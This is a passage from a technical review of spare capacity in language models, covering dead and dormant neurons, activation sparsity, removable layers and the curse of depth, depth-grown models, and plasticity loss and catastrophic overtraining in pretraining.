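Many current models use a gated neuron called SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted gated design and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one of them through an activation function, and multiplies the results:

$$a = u\,f(z), \qquad z = \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad u = \sum_j q_j x_j$$

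In SwiGLU, $f$ is the SiLU function, $f(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. If $z$ is very negative, $f(z)$ is close to zero and the neuron outputs almost nothing, whatever $u$ is. With $v_k$ and $\delta_k$ defined as before, the gradients for one input are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_k} = \delta_k\, u f(z), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial q_j} = \Big(\sum_k \delta_k v_k\Big) f(z)\, x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \Big(\sum_k \delta_k v_k\Big) u f'(z)\, x_j$$

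If $f$ were ReLU, both $f(z)$ and $f'(z)$ would be zero for negative $z$, so all three gradients would vanish and the neuron could die. With SiLU, the gradients only become small. At $z = -6$, SiLU's slope is about −0.012, roughly 300,000 times as steep as GeLU's there. SiLU's slope doesn't get as close to zero as GeLU's is at −6 until $z$ is about −20.

In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter gated model with ReLU and with SiLU. The activation function's outputs were exactly zero 94.8% of the time with ReLU and 0.0002% of the time with SiLU.

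In the ReLU model, a large fraction of neurons also had incoming gate weights less than a thousandth of the average size. This is good evidence that they were dead rather than rarely active, because weight decay keeps shrinking the weights of a neuron that gets no gradient, while a neuron that fired occasionally would have received gradients to counteract this. This check requires no text sample, so it could help settle the question about OPT.

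The dead neurons disappeared when Lomeli and colleagues trained with SiLU and switched to ReLU only for the last 5% of steps. About 80% of the outputs were still zero after the switch. A model can therefore have most of its neurons off for any given token without any being permanently off.

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports consistently few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and more in the early layers of OPT-6.7B and Phi-2. It suggests the difference arises because Llama, Qwen and Mistral use the SiLU activation function.

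Some researchers still choose ReLU because hardware can save computation by skipping the zeros it produces. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter gated model with 5,632 neurons per layer. On average, 911 of them fired for each token. A small penalty on activations reduced this to 29, while average accuracy on seven tests fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%.

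With the penalty, over 30% of the neurons died, most within the first billion tokens of training. The test here was looser than the one for OPT, because a neuron counted as dead if it did not fire during one training step of about a million tokens. By the earlier calculation, such a neuron could still fire nearly 60 times in 20 million tokens.

Cetin and colleagues then revived almost all the dead neurons. After every training step, they replaced each dead neuron's gate weights with 90% of the old values plus 10% of new random values, which is like applying Shrink and Perturb only to dead neurons. Accuracy rose to 46.6%, but the model's loss did not improve (2.298, against 2.297 without the repair). Reviving about a third of the neurons did little for the model's original task. The researchers did not test whether the revived neurons would have helped the model learn a new task.

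### How many neurons a single token needs

Exact zeros are rare in SwiGLU models, so researchers now measure how many small activations a model can do without. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept the largest activations in each layer until they made up a chosen fraction of the layer's total absolute activation, and set the rest to zero. If five neurons have activations 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the fraction is 90%, the first three stay and the other two become zero. The researchers did this separately for each token and looked for the highest share of zeros at which a model kept at least 99% of its original accuracy.

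The table gives this share for the neurons' final outputs, averaged over a set of standard tests. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74% | 84% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 69% |

Larger models tended to tolerate having more of their activations set to zero. Most of these models could do without the same share or more after instruction tuning, so there is no sign that tuning generally puts idle neurons to use. Qwen2.5-3B, however, could do without only a smaller share after tuning.

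The method zeroes different neurons for each token, so a neuron zeroed for one token may be among the most important for the next. These percentages therefore don't measure spare capacity. They also varied considerably from task to task.

Mixture-of-experts models replace each feed-forward block with many smaller ones (the experts) and send each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of its 128 experts per token, so about 94% of them are idle for each token by design. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the experts can also do without many of their activations, about the same share as in ordinary models.

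### Utilised rank

Another approach is to ask how many independent directions a layer uses, whichever neurons are involved. Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, did this at Apple for image classifiers. A layer with weight matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into $Wx$. The researchers restricted the inputs to the $k_S$ directions in which they vary most, and the outputs to the $k_T$ directions in which *they* vary most:

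$$W' = P_T\, W\, P_S$$

Here $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the projections that discard everything outside those directions. For each layer, they searched for the smallest $k_S$ and $k_T$ that each lowered accuracy by at most about 0.1%. The smaller of the two is the layer's utilised rank. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, values of 300 and 270 would give a utilised rank of 270, or 35% of the maximum.

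Two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, used on average 35% (ViT-B/16) and 20% (ViT-L/16) of the available rank. This could not be seen from the original weight matrices alone, whose rank was 94% and 81% of the maximum. After compression and some fine-tuning, the larger model kept its accuracy of 79.5% with a quarter of its parameters.

How much of the space a network uses depends heavily on its training data. After pre-training on a much broader collection of images, utilisation was 69%, about twice the figure for training on ImageNet alone. (The paper calls this pre-training self-supervised in some places and weakly supervised in another.) Utilisation fell again when the researchers fine-tuned the whole pre-trained network on ImageNet, especially in the later layers. The ImageNet models therefore had unused directions that richer data could have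 filled.

There is mathematical reason to think that later training could still fill this capacity. For one input, the gradient for $W$ is the matrix $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ lists the rates at which the loss changes with the layer's outputs. If no training input has a component in some direction, gradient descent never changes how $W$ acts on that direction. Once new data has such a component, training starts to change how $W$ acts on it, and this change has no effect on old inputs that lack the component. Unused input directions are more promising as spare capacity than dead neurons, because no flat part of an activation function blocks the gradient.

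Jha and Reagen (2025) made the closest measurements on language models in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*. They trained small Llama-style models of 70 to 250 million parameters with feed-forward layers of different widths. They computed the variances $\lambda_i$ of a layer's activations along independent directions and used them to calculate the effective number of directions in two ways. The participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, mostly reflects the strongest directions, while an entropy-based count gives weak directions more weight. For variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 1.9 and the entropy-based count is 2.6.

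Doubling the width of the layers roughly doubled the entropy-based count but raised the participation ratio by only about 30 to 50%, with a lot of scatter. Most of the added width therefore went to directions with low variance. Some of these may be spare, but an important, rare feature also has low variance, so we can't tell the two apart with this measure.

### What fine-tuning data can reach

A ReLU neuron that is silent on general text can learn during fine-tuning only if it fires. Suppose its firing rate is at the limit of 3 in 20 million tokens. During fine-tuning on 10 million tokens of similar text, it will fire once or twice and learn almost nothing. If the text is instead about a specialised subject whose vocabulary triggers the neuron once every thousand tokens, it will fire 10,000 times, and each firing can change its weights.

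Counting the neurons that stay silent on general text can't distinguish these cases, because the result depends on data the person counting may never have seen.

Changes in earlier layers can also make a dead neuron start firing. This is probably less likely for dead neurons near the start of the network, as in OPT, and impossible if fine-tuning leaves the earlier layers frozen.

In SwiGLU models, nearly every neuron gets some gradient from nearly any text, so the data doesn't sharply divide neurons into trainable and untrainable. A dead-neuron count near zero is therefore very weak evidence about how much such a model could still learn.

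## Language model layers that can be removed

Engineers can delete a fifth to a half of the layers in many language models without much changing how well the models answer multiple-choice questions. Most of the removable layers are in the second half of the network, whereas OPT's dead neurons were in the first half. Whole idle layers would provide much more spare capacity than scattered idle neurons. However, many of these layers matter for arithmetic and for writing long answers, and training a model to reason better doesn't seem to make it use the idle ones.

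### Deleting up to half the layers

Since each transformer layer $\ell$ adds its output to the list $h_\ell$ that it received for a token, the next layer gets

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Each layer $\ell$ adds its output to a running list of numbers, $h_\ell$, called the residual stream. If a layer's output is small compared with $h_\ell$, the next layer gets nearly the same input with or without it.

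In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues used this to choose which layers to delete. For a block of $n$ consecutive layers, they measured the angle between the stream going in and the stream coming out, at the last token of each text:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+n}\rVert}\right)$$

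A distance of 0 means the direction hasn't changed, and 0.5 means it has turned by a right angle. They deleted the block with the smallest average distance, which was usually a late one. The last layer generally had to stay, because it changes the stream a lot. They sometimes then "healed" the model by training low-rank adapters on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

The main test was MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers from the Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models.

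Healing helped only modestly on MMLU but much more on next-token prediction. Without healing, the prediction loss jumped at about the same point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. With healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, even past that point.

Gromov and colleagues also tried simply deleting the deepest layers except the last. This worked badly without healing, but with healing it worked almost as well as the angle method. They take this as evidence that healing mostly repairs the mismatch where the network was cut, rather than teaching the model new knowledge.

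Choosing layers by angle alone does not work reliably on every model. In *SimDiff* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that it worked fairly well on LLaMA2-7B, but that the performance of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B collapsed abruptly after a certain number of deletions. Their own method also considers how large a change each layer makes. When they used it to remove a quarter of LLaMA2-7B's layers, without healing, the model kept 91% of its average score on ten language tests. One test inflated that figure somewhat, because its score rose from 37.5% to 60.6% after pruning. Without that test, the model kept about 86%.

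### Why late layers change so little

Most current language models use pre-layer normalisation, in which each block processes a copy of the residual stream rescaled to a standard size and adds its output to the unscaled stream. At the start of training, the blocks' outputs are therefore about equally large, while the stream grows with each block.

Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 to the residual stream, at right angles to the stream's current direction. After 4 layers the stream has length 2, so the next layer's vector is half as long as the stream and turns it by about 27 degrees. After 64 layers the stream has length 8, and the next layer turns it by only about 7 degrees. Training could make up for this by enlarging the weights of the late layers. But as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, most training includes weight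 decay, which works against larger weights.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, give the problem its name and analyse it through the derivative of a block:

$$\frac{\partial h_{\ell+1}}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, and LN is the normalisation. Because normalisation divides by the size of the stream, the second term shrinks as the stream grows, and the block comes closer to copying its input. If weights and activations are independent and normally distributed, the stream's variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. Trained networks don't satisfy these assumptions exactly, but in LLaMA2-7B the measured derivatives get closer to the identity in deeper layers.

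A controlled comparison supports the view that the placement of normalisation affects which layers can be removed. Sun and colleagues trained two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalised. In the model that normalised before each block, most layers after the first could be removed with negligible loss of performance. The model that normalised after each block needed its late layers, but its early ones were dispensable. BERT-Large, an older model that also normalises after each block, showed the same pattern.

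Unlike a dead ReLU neuron, a late layer that barely changes its input can still learn during ordinary fine-tuning. If the layers above it also nearly copy their inputs, they pass the gradient back nearly unchanged, so its output gets about as strong a training signal as the last layer's output.

How many layers do little depends on how deep the model is. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), Muhtar, Song and colleagues trained models of 12 to 32 layers with the same width. They replaced each layer in turn with the linear map that best imitated it, and counted the layer as useful if the model's loss rose by more than 10%. The share of useful layers, which they call the usefulness score, fell from 0.75 at 12 layers to 0.53 at 32. That would be 9 useful layers in the shallow model and 17 in the deep one. (A table in the same paper gives 12 of 12 and 18 of 32, so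 the exact shares are uncertain, but they fall either way.)

So the deeper model had more useful layers, but not in proportion to its depth. It also predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 13.47 against 13.72. The 10% threshold is strict compared with this difference. At a perplexity of 13.5, the loss is about 2.6, and raising it by 10% brings the perplexity to about 17.5. A layer could fall below the threshold and still contribute far more than the 0.25 points that separated the two models.

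Adding layers can make very deep models worse. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that models with standard pre-layer normalisation stopped improving beyond 256 layers and were worse at 512, while models with a redesigned residual stream kept improving up to 512.

### What the late layers do

Csordás and colleagues tested what late layers contribute by skipping one layer at a time, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. They measured how much the output of each later layer changed compared with a normal run.

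Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' outputs a lot, but skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. Yet the second-half layers mattered about as much for predicting the next token, so they contribute to the prediction mostly without building on one another's results.

In a second version of the test, the researchers skipped a layer only for tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. This suggests that late layers mostly refine the choice of the next token and don't compute intermediate results for later tokens to use. The leading candidates for the next token that can be read from the residual stream also start to match the model's final candidates around the middle of the network.

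Csordás and colleagues then asked whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. They took two Qwen 2.5 models, with 28 and 48 layers, and for every pair of layers trained a linear map to predict the larger model's stream from the smaller model's. If the larger model's extra layers did something new, the maps should predict the stream at those layers badly. Instead, each layer matched best with the layer at the same relative depth, such as halfway up both models.

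The larger model therefore seems to spread much the same computation over more, smaller steps. But the evidence comes from only one pair of models, and the maps could miss new computation that affects only a small part of the stream.

Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, seemed to use all its layers, with the early ones collecting information separately until about layer 40. Its late layers still had little effect on future tokens.

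### Layers that matter for reasoning but not for quizzes

The main objection to calling late layers idle is that most of the evidence comes from easy tests. Gromov and colleagues had already noticed this. In their experiments, removing any layers from Llama-2-70B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on a test of common sense.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, showed that which layers seem removable can depend as much on the scoring method as on the questions. They removed one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and gave the models the same MMLU questions in different formats. When they scored the models by the probabilities assigned to the possible answers, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models had to write out their answers, removing middle or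 deep layers also lowered scores sharply.

The effect of removing a layer also depended on the task. When the task was to look up a stored value, removing one of the first few layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B cut accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing any other layer made almost no difference. On GSM8K, removing certain individual layers from Qwen3-8B, including the last, cut accuracy by more than 50 points.

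Longer answers give a pruned model more chances to fail. A small shift in the probabilities can leave its choice among four options unchanged, but a written solution may need 200 tokens in a row without a serious mistake. If the model makes a serious mistake on 0.5% of tokens, only about 37% of its 200-token solutions will have none.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for only the first token of the answer to sums like (7 + 5) − 6. Removing single layers near the middle still lowered accuracy substantially. Deleting certain layers also made models worse at closing brackets in code.

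Retraining repaired only part of this damage. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned each pruned model on answers written by its intact version. With general instruction data, Llama recovered to about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required written answers. They then fine-tuned all the weights on GSM8K's training problems, which should have made recovery easier. Llama's GSM8K accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 65.2% (89.4% before pruning) and Mistral-7B only 11.3% (46.1% before pruning).

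Much more retraining didn't fully restore maths performance in the one public model that Shrestha and colleagues could check, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth. Its developers had removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and retrained the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After some further fine-tuning by Shrestha and colleagues, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original model's accuracy. The developers reported better results after additional training on maths, code and instructions, so the low score isn't a hard limit.

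These results are also weak evidence against a reserve of spare capacity in the remaining layers. If those layers had plenty of room, retraining should have let them take over the work of the removed layers. They took over at most some of it, since part of the recovery probably came from repairing the mismatch where layers were removed. The evidence is weak because most of these experiments used only modest retraining.

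Even on the harder tests of maths, coding and summarising, removing some of the early layers in Qwen-2.5-7B, or some of the deeper ones in Llama-3.1-8B, had minimal effect. As with silent neurons, though, a layer that seems unused may still matter for tasks that no one has tested.

### Training for long reasoning did not increase depth

If later training readily made use of idle layers, models trained to solve much harder problems should use more of their layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) tested this in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* by comparing Qwen 2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to write long chains of reasoning.

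Effective depth is defined partly by the angle between a layer's output and the residual stream. In the first half of these networks, the outputs mostly point against the stream, which suggests the layers are erasing or replacing information. Later outputs point along the stream and strengthen what is already there. The effective depth is the layer where this change happens. The table shows it as a share of all layers, on GSM8K and on the much harder problems from AIME 2024, a school maths contest.

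| Model size | Layers | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, long reasoning | AIME, base | AIME, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The shares hardly changed, except that the 7B model's share rose on GSM8K but not on the harder problems. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models reason better because they write more, rather than because they compute more deeply for each token. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so a 1,000-token solution takes 1,000 passes through the network.

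These measurements are rough. On one alternative measure, the 1.5B reasoning model had an effective depth of 0.07 on GSM8K, against 0.82 for its base model, but the real difference is very unlikely to be that large. DeepSeek made these models by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, so the comparison doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues disabled one layer at a time in four versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, one fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning, and one trained with reinforcement learning. The most important layers for maths, layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama, were largely the same in every version. Removing one of these layers cut accuracy by 60–80%. None of the training methods seems to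 have turned an unimportant layer into a critical one. The test could miss a new function that training had spread over several layers, since removing any one of them might do little harm.

Song and colleagues interpret similar tests differently, arguing that fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers spreads reasoning more evenly across the layers. But their fine-tuned Llama was slightly less sensitive to losing deep layers, which is not evidence that fine-tuning made it rely on them more.

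Training directly on a task that needs several steps also had little effect. Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic for 10,000 steps. A summary measure suggested that the model used much more of its depth afterward, but in individual problems the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. Small models they trained from scratch on similar data did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. This suggests that initial training largely determines how a model uses its depth and ordinary fine-tuning changes it little.

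These findings describe what training did by default and don't establish whether someone could deliberately put these layers to use, as researchers have done with weights freed by pruning.

### Models grown layer by layer

Changing the initial training can make late layers more useful. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) studies models that start shallow and gain layers during training. An existing method, MIDAS, starts with a block of four layers. At intervals, it copies the middle block, inserts the copy next to the original, and continues training, so the two can become different. LIDAS, the researchers' variant, instead copies the four layers around the exact middle of the network.

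The comparison used 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters. On a task that required keeping track of variables, an ordinary model's intermediate results were about as accurate at layer 18 as at layer 24. In the grown models, accuracy kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also did more harm in the grown models.

The next table shows how the models performed. The synthetic reasoning tasks include keeping track of variables, and the last two columns give results after extra training on mathematical web text.

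| Model | Loss on held-out text | Maths word problems | Synthetic reasoning | Word problems, extra maths | Synthetic reasoning, extra maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% | 23.3% | 42.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% | 17.8% | 50.6% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% | 24.0% | 55.5% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% | 24.6% | 53.0% |

The grown models were better at reasoning even though they predicted text no better than the ordinary model, and MIDAS made training about 29% faster. LayerNorm Scaling, Sun and colleagues' proposed fix for the curse of depth, multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ to slow the growth of the residual stream. In these tests it didn't make the late layers more useful, and by some measures the model trained with it used even less of its depth than the ordinary one. Slowing the stream's growth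 may not be enough to make late layers useful.

Growing works better, possibly because the added layers start as copies of layers that already do something useful. An ordinary model's late layers start with random weights and can end up making small corrections.

The extra maths training closed most of the gap between the ordinary model and the grown models on word problems, leaving them about a point apart. It closed much less of the gap on the synthetic reasoning tasks, where the ordinary model was still at least ten points behind.

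## Whether language models also lose the ability to learn

The image classifiers and game-playing agents described earlier got worse at learning as training went on. If language models do the same, long training would limit what fine-tuning can add to them, however many idle neurons or layers they have. Small language models do lose a little of their ability to learn, but only when they are trained well beyond the amount that makes the best use of a given computing budget, as some are. Separately, after very long training, some models forget more of their old skills during fine-tuning.

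### Learning Vietnamese after many rounds of other languages

The most direct test comes from Zyphra, an AI company in San Francisco. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, then returned to English and continued for up to 48 cycles. The models had 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. The researchers call each turn with a language a task. Each task used 5 billion tokens, so a full cycle used 40 billion.

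At the end of each cycle, they copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, checking its loss on other Vietnamese text along the way. They then discarded the copy and went on training the original, so Vietnamese was new to the model every time. The score was the area under the loss curve (AUC), which amounts to the average loss over the Vietnamese run. For cycle $k$, they report the change since the first cycle:

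$$100 \times \left(\frac{\text{AUC}_k}{\text{AUC}_1} - 1\right)$$

A positive value means that the model did worse on Vietnamese than it had after one cycle.

Most models improved at first, because what they learned from the other languages helped with Vietnamese. The 53-million-parameter model's score improved by about 0.5%, and the largest model's by more than 1.5%. But every model's score eventually started getting worse. This happened within the first cycle or so for the two smallest models, and after about seven cycles for the 83-million-parameter model.

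Neither outdated gradient averages nor repeated text seems to explain the decline in learning. The training procedure keeps running averages of past gradients, which could slow learning when outdated, but the researchers reset them at the start of each task. Each language had 100 billion tokens of training text, enough for 20 cycles without repetition, and all the turning points came before any text would have repeated.

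A third explanation is harder to exclude. The score depends on both how well a model predicts Vietnamese at the start of the test and how fast it improves from there, so part of the worsening could have come from the model's existing knowledge becoming less useful for Vietnamese. Learning could also have started to slow before the turning point without the score showing it, because the model's initial predictions were still getting better.

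The loss also occurs without abrupt switches between languages. The researchers trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, which is closer to how developers normally train language models, and all three still eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The 27-million model's score fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. This suggests that mixing delays the loss, but the starting levels were measured at different points, after 5 billion tokens in the mixed run and 40 billion in the other.

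### How the onset grows with model size

One test per cycle was too coarse to locate each turning point, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues added tests within cycles. But the Vietnamese score depended on which language the model had just been trained on. English helped most, and the difference between the best and worst languages was about 2%, often large enough to hide the change they were looking for. So they tested only after Chinese, German and Russian, which had similar effects, and averaged each score with its neighbours. They took the lowest point of the smoothed curve as the onset of plasticity loss.

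They then fitted a power law to the eight onsets, where $T$ is the number of tasks and $P$ the number of parameters:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

The table compares the measured onsets with the values this law gives.

| Parameters | Measured onset (tasks) | Training tokens by then | Onset according to the law (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 9 |
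| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 138 |

For a model with 1 billion parameters, $P^{0.8269}$ is about 27.7 million, so $T$ is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters, $T$ is about five times as large, because $7^{0.8269}$ is about 5, which gives 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens. Doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8, and the researchers conclude that making models larger is an inefficient way to prevent the loss.

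These are long extrapolations. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters are about 3 and 22 times the size of the largest one tested. The standard error of the exponent is 0.10, which with only eight data points gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 1.08. That interval includes 1, which would mean that the onset grows in proportion to model size. Given the same errors, the onset for the 7-billion model could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 34 trillion tokens.

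A straight line fits the eight points almost as well as the power law, though it is worse at predicting a point left out of the fit. The line gives nearly the same onset for 1 billion parameters (1.9 trillion tokens) but a later one for 7 billion (12.6 trillion). The models also differed in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. It fell from 0.003 for the smallest model to 0.001 for the largest, and the smaller steps may have contributed to the delay in larger models.

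A model learns Vietnamese best at the onset, and its ability to learn it can decline slowly afterward. The 27-million-parameter model reached its onset at 80 billion tokens, but until 320 billion tokens it still learned Vietnamese better than it had after its first cycle.

The onsets also came late by the usual standards of training. A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Even counting every parameter, the eight models had received roughly 20 to 80 times that amount by their onsets. Zyphra's summary of the work, *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning*, describes these as practical amounts of training for small models, which is reasonable because developers often train small models far beyond the rule to make them cheaper to run for a given quality. The summary adds that the loss of plasticity may take a surprisingly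 long time to appear in extremely large models.

### Dormant neurons and idle attention heads

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also tracked dormant neurons in Zyphra's language models as the models lost plasticity, counting those with a dormancy score of at most 0.01 on Vietnamese text. In the 53-million and 106-million-parameter models, the share of dormant neurons rose over the cycles, and most were in a single late layer. Over 95% of neurons became dormant in layer eight of nine in the smaller model, and nearly 80% in layer ten of eleven in the larger one.

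The 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity than either of these two. Its share of dormant neurons did not rise after the fifth cycle, but its learning kept getting worse, so growing dormancy can't be the only cause.

The 95% of neurons counted as dormant may not have become less active, because the dormancy score is relative to the layer's average. If 95% of the neurons are at or below 1% of that average, the other 5% must be about 20 times as active as the average, and a rise in their activity alone could produce this result. The models use GeLU, so most of the dormant neurons probably still received some gradient.

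The researchers then looked for idle parts in the attention blocks. Each attention block consists of several heads, which separately compute how much weight to give to each earlier token. If a head gives weights $p_1, \dots, p_s$ to $s$ tokens, its entropy is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero if a head puts all its attention weight on one token and highest if it gives every token the same weight. A head counted as lazy if its average entropy was above 90% of the maximum, equivalent to spreading its attention evenly over about 500 tokens or more. Such a head does little besides average the text. A head counted as collapsed if its entropy was below 10% of the maximum, equivalent to attending to about two tokens at most.

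Whole layers went idle in these ways, but the timing relative to the loss of plasticity differed between models. In the 12-million-parameter model, the first layer's heads increasingly collapsed. In the 53-million-parameter model, the last layer collapsed for several cycles and then recovered. In the 106-million-parameter model, the last layer became lazy before the loss of plasticity began, while the share of collapsed heads across the model fell as its learning got worse.

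The average size of the weights did not track the loss reliably either. In the 53-million-parameter model, it rose while the model was still getting better at learning Vietnamese, and in the 106-million-parameter model, it fell for twelve cycles after the loss began. No single measure explains the loss, and the researchers did not test whether resetting neurons or any other repair would prevent it.

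The two larger models give the most useful evidence about spare capacity. They had more and more dormant neurons, but ordinary training on a new language did not use them well enough to keep learning from slowing down. This agrees with the retraining experiment on Atari agents. It doesn't show whether resetting the neurons could have helped.

### Long pretraining can make fine-tuning more destructive

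Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that their estimate for 1 billion parameters agrees with an earlier finding about OLMo-1B, a real model of that size. OLMo-1B is an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining. The finding comes from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, in which Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned these copies to follow instructions and compared the results.

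Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always gave a better model. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on school science questions, than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Its performance matched that of a copy pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model with up to 3 trillion tokens.

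They traced the effect to the models' growing sensitivity to changes in their weights. In a controlled experiment, they pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. At first, extra pretraining improved the model more than the extra damage hurt it. Beyond some point the damage grew faster, so the noisy model got worse with more pretraining. With larger noise, that point came earlier. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

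A simple model shows how this can happen. Springer and colleagues consider a network made of two linear layers, each of width $d$, which learns a set of features one by one, the strongest first. If a feature has strength $\sigma$, learning it reduces the loss by $\sigma^2$. But the network has to store it in both layers, and noise of size $\gamma$ on those weights then adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the loss. The net change is

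$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2 = (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the term $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss of the noisy network by 0.5, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Without noise, learning either feature would lower the loss. A network that keeps learning weaker and weaker features will therefore pass a point where each new one raises the loss more, by making the network more sensitive to noise, than it lowers the loss by improving the fit.

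An overtrained model may learn a new task well but lose more of its old skills in the process. This is a different problem from the failure to learn in Zyphra's test, where the model does worse on the new language. The clearest example of this loss is OLMo-1B's training on images. With longer pretraining, the model did better on the image task but lost more on tests of general skills. On one test of common sense, the loss outweighed the gain from pretraining.

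The two problems can overlap. The drop in following instructions was on the task OLMo-1B had just been fine-tuned for, although that task also relies on general skills. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each of their small models, performance on ordinary web text still deteriorated with long pretraining for four of six fine-tuning tasks, and performance on the new task itself deteriorated for two. Forgetting was the more common problem. The agreement between the two studies at about 2 trillion tokens may be a coincidence.

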